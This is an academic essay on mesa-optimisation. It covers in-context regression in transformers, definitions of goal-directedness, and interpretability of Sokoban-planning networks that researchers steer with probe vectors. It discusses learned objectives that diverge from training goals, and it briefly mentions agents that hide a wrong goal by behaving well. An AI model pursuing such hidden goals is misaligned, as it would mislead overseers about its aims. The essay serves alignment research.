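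Linear attention builds a matrix from the examples in the prompt, and this step is the part that deserves to be called learning. Sceptics object that one step of gradient descent on a linear model is just a matrix multiplication, and linear attention can do any matrix multiplication. This is true if the context is fixed, since the layer then multiplies each query by the same matrix, but it isn't true of the prompt as a whole. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that "linear" attention is not linear in its input tokens. Doubling every number in the prompt multiplies this layer's answer by eight, from $1.5$ to $12$, whereas a matrix multiplication would only double it.

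Still, the sceptics have a point, because the matrix that the layer builds is, up to a constant, the sum of each output times its input. If computing that sum makes the layer an optimiser, then a spreadsheet cell that computes a covariance is also an optimiser.

The case for an internal optimiser is stronger in deeper networks, because each step starts from the residuals left by the previous one, as in training. This process is a search only in the weak sense that gradient descent is.

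It is less clear whether such a network represents its objective explicitly. If it did, an experimenter could change the objective without changing the search. But the squared error exists here only as a rule for responding to residuals, and the model weights fix that rule, so no activation could be overwritten to make the network minimise the absolute error instead. The same is true of a hand-written program whose only instruction is to add $0.1\,(y-wx)\,x$ to $w$, yet most people would call that program an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues' definition doesn't settle whether such cases count as optimisers.

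### Mesa-optimisation in sequence models

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, use the term deliberately. They call the mechanism they found a mesa-optimiser to emphasise that the network acquired it in training and that nobody built it in. This keeps one half of the original definition. For the other half they offer a hypothesis, that the network fits a series of inner parameters $\Phi_t$ as tokens arrive, using the gradient of an inner loss, and predicts the next token from them.

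Their networks are closer to language models than the regression networks are, because they learn only to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest task, each item $s_{t+1}$ is an unknown matrix times the previous item $s_t$. The inner loss treats every pair of neighbours so far as a training example:

$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2 .$$

The network has to assemble these pairs itself. After training, a linear probe could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output at the current item, so the first layer seems to combine neighbouring items.

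When the pairs were supplied ready-made, a single layer of linear attention learned one gradient step almost exactly. A six-layer linear network was harder to interpret. Sixteen numbers could replace 3,200 in each attention head, but the resulting formula was so convoluted that von Oswald and colleagues couldn't connect it exactly to their theory, so they used probes. In standard transformers with three and seven softmax layers, the error fell with context length almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of their theoretical algorithm. The match is more impressive because they had tuned that algorithm for its own accuracy, not to imitate the networks.

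The theoretical algorithm is an odd kind of search, however. It doesn't move $\Phi$ a little at each layer. Its layers gradually transform the current item $s_t$ into an approximation of

$$\Big(\sum_{t'} s_{t'}s_{t'}^\top+\tfrac1\lambda I\Big)^{-1}s_t ,$$

where $1/\lambda$ is a ridge penalty, and a single gradient step at the end then gives nearly the least-squares prediction. A network that worked only in this way would never go through a series of candidate parameters. The probes point to a mixture, in which the transformed input and the prediction both improve from layer to layer. But a probe for the right answer will find improvement in any network that gets closer to the answer with depth.

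One of their experiments comes close to the mismatch that worries Hubinger and colleagues. They gave the trained sequence models ordinary regression problems, with inputs and outputs as alternating items. The models did learn from the examples, but less well than they could have, because they went on pairing every item with the next one. They therefore also tried to predict each new input from the previous output. Take the sequence $1, 2, 2, 4, 3$, which contains the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and the query $3$. Least squares on the two real pairs gives a weight of $2$ and the answer $6$. Least squares on all four neighbouring pairs gives

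$$\frac{1\cdot2+2\cdot2+2\cdot4+4\cdot3}{1+4+4+16}=\frac{26}{25}=1.04$$

and the answer $3.12$. The inner loss that suited the training data is the wrong one for the new task, and the network reduces it anyway. This is a real case of a learned procedure carrying over to new data while its objective doesn't fit, although the only consequence is a bad prediction.

Zheng and colleagues asked when training produces such a mechanism. They studied one layer of linear attention on sequences in which each coordinate is multiplied at every step by its own fixed factor, a complex number of absolute value 1. They proved that if the coordinates of the first item are drawn independently from one distribution centred on zero, such as a normal distribution, training from a suitable starting point leads to a layer that performs one gradient step on the inner loss.

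The resulting mesa-optimiser can be very poor. With normally distributed first items and long sequences, its predictions are on average a fifth of the correct value. The step size is a compromise over all the training sequences, but the error of a single step depends on how large the first item is. The layer succeeds if each first item has only one nonzero coordinate, always of the same size.

Zheng and colleagues also proved that training doesn't generally lead to plain gradient descent. When every sequence started from the same vector of ones, the trained matrices looked like a form of preconditioned gradient descent. So even in a one-layer model, whether step 1 of the argument is true depends on the training data.

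### Objectives inferred from behaviour

Some critics doubt that internal search matters as much as the definition implies. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* treats a system as having beliefs and goals whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. On this view a tree tries to catch sunlight, whether the tree or evolution did the computing. A game-playing network that simply picks the move with the highest estimated score will keep pursuing points in new situations as long as its estimates remain accurate. But a planner with a clearly represented objective may fail to pursue it in an unfamiliar place, because its model of the world is wrong there.

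The best reply is that with an internal description we at least know where to expect the failure. If a planner relies on a model of the world, it should go wrong where that model does. A behavioural objective summarises what the system has done so far but doesn't explain why the pattern held, so we can't use it to predict when the pattern will end. For example, two behavioural objectives fit the record of the agent in the maze with red doors equally well.

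Others share the concern about search but find "mesa-optimiser" too narrow. A system may be dangerous even if search for a wrong goal explains only *some* of its behaviour, just as a prisoner who spends one hour a day planning an escape is nearly as great a risk as one who thinks of nothing else. One can also drop search from the definition altogether, since the danger is that a system's abilities carry over to new situations when its objective does not. That argument seems sound, but the remedies still depend on the definition, because looking inside a network for a represented objective can help only if the network has one. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

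Researchers have tried to turn the behavioural view into a measurement. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is goal-directed towards an objective to the extent that we can predict its decisions well by assuming it is optimising that objective. A mouse that keeps moving towards the cheese in a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low.

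For regression networks, this measure and the mechanistic definition disagree in both directions. A lookup table filled with least-squares answers is as accurate as possible, so the hypothesis that it optimises accuracy predicts its outputs perfectly, although it performs no search. A layer that takes a gradient step outputs $1.5$ where the accurate answer is $6$, so the same hypothesis predicts its output badly. A later method by Everitt and colleagues would partly address this by first estimating a system's capability and then measuring how fully the system uses it.

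Rajcic and Søgaard raise problems for the behavioural approach in general. If a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good, and wandering can't be told apart from searching. It is also hard to say how specific the mouse's goal is, since it might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. And when two mice compete, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, which quickly makes the calculation intractable.

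They think that looking inside the system doesn't help much, because different internal states can serve the same goal and part of a goal may lie in the environment. As a demonstration, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned, but it did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded and that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively.

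The conclusion goes well beyond what the experiment shows. A failed probe of raw weights shows only that this probe couldn't read the task from them. Something in a running network could still function as a goal, and researchers usually look for goals and plans in activations. The point about specificity is harder to answer, and the two losses that share a first gradient step show that it applies to in-context learning too.

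Current work on AI agents tends to combine behavioural and internal approaches. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds probes of internal representations to behavioural tests because an agent may fail at a goal through lack of ability, and an agent with the wrong goal may behave well because that is useful to it. Definitions can also mix the two approaches implicitly. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that treats intentionality as a "behavioral profile" and checks, for instance, whether a system keeps its goal when someone tries to redirect it. Yet the lowest level on the test's scale for purpose is "No goal representation", which describes the system's internals.

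### Planning in Sokoban

Research on the puzzle game Sokoban shows what it takes to go from describing a model's behaviour to identifying its mechanism. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on the game, without giving it a model of the rules or a planning procedure. They took a "behaviourist approach" to whether it plans, and asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly. They looked for three signs of planning: success on unfamiliar levels, learning from limited data and better performance with extra computing time.

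The network showed all three. It solved 99 per cent of new levels, and it did nearly as well with seven boxes as with the four it had trained on. When it was trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The gap for a smaller version was 33.5 points. Forcing the network to wait for up to ten moves before acting raised its success on harder levels by about 5 per cent.

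These signs are suggestive, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce them too. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a network of the same type. They counted a network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. Linear probes on the activations at each square could predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes became more accurate when the network had extra time.

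They then tried to change the agent's plans. In levels designed with a short route and a long one, they added the probes' vectors to the activations to make the agent choose the long one. In the last layer, this worked in 98.8 per cent of attempts for the agent's own route and 80.6 per cent for a box's route, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 per cent for random vectors. So the agent acts on the information the probes detect. The evidence that it *evaluates* plans is weaker, and consists mainly of examples in which it planned a route, apparently found it blocked, and replaced it.

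Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filled much of that gap in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. In another network of this type, they found sets of activations, called path channels, that each represent movement in one direction. The network's weights extend a path square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the other, but both stayed active when the researchers cut the connections responsible.

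This is much closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition than a gradient step on a regression problem.

| | Regression by updating targets | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Weight vectors, which the residuals imply | Paths, which the activations contain |
| Comparison between options | None | Competing paths suppress each other |
| Objective | A response to each error, with no total | Path strength, which targets raise and obstacles lower |
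| Result | A number | A series of moves that change the board |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist and that the network they studied is one. They add that in-context linear regression, even if it does optimise a loss, "doesn't constitute agentic behavior". But their own example doesn't fit the definition perfectly. The training reward penalised every move, yet the strength of a path doesn't reflect its length. The network tends to choose short paths because they connect to the target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. Part of its objective is therefore in the timing of the search, not in anything the network represents. If this is true of the clearest known case, the requirement that the objective be "explicitly represented" is probably too strict.

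### What each description predicts

For the regression layer and the Sokoban network, the descriptions support these predictions:

| Description | New inputs | Removing a part | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural match with gradient descent | Reliable only near the tested range | No prediction | No prediction |
| Exact rewriting as gradient descent | Covers every input for which the derivation holds | No prediction | No prediction |
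| Each layer takes a gradient step on residuals | Fails when inputs are too large for the learning rate | Deleting a residual deletes that example's influence | Repeating the layer approaches least squares |
| The network extends and compares paths | Works on larger boards if long paths stay stable | Deleting path channels ruins long plans | Helps on levels that need long plans |

For the earlier examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and the query $3$, if the layer works on residuals, setting the second residual to zero should lower its answer from $1.5$ to $0.3$. Applying the layer ten times should raise the answer to about $5.66$, approaching $6$. Neither prediction follows from knowing only that the layer's answers match those of gradient descent.

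Taufeeque and colleagues tested the predictions for Sokoban by erasing what the path channels carried over from one step to the next, and the rate of solved levels dropped by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other channels caused a drop of 10.5 per cent. There were fewer of these other channels, but erasing an equal number of path channels still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent. They also reasoned that paths would fade before they connected on a large board, so they made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong. A network trained on 10 by 10 boards then solved a 40 by 40 level. Someone who knew only the network's behaviour would probably not have thought of this change.

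Improvement with extra computation is weak evidence of planning by itself, since the regression layer also improves when it is repeated. The two networks differ in what they compute. The Sokoban network predicts where boxes will go if it pushes them and chooses its moves accordingly, while the regression network finds weights that fit examples it has already received. The regression network's answer can't change those examples, and its loss doesn't measure any effects the answer might have.

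A language model's ability to fit a regression to a prompt is not evidence that it has goals in the stronger sense, though it may well have them. Suppose that answering $0$ would make every later target $0$ too, and so trivial to predict. A planner that minimised its future errors would answer $0$. The regression layer would still answer $1.5$, because its computation does not depend on how its answer affects later targets.
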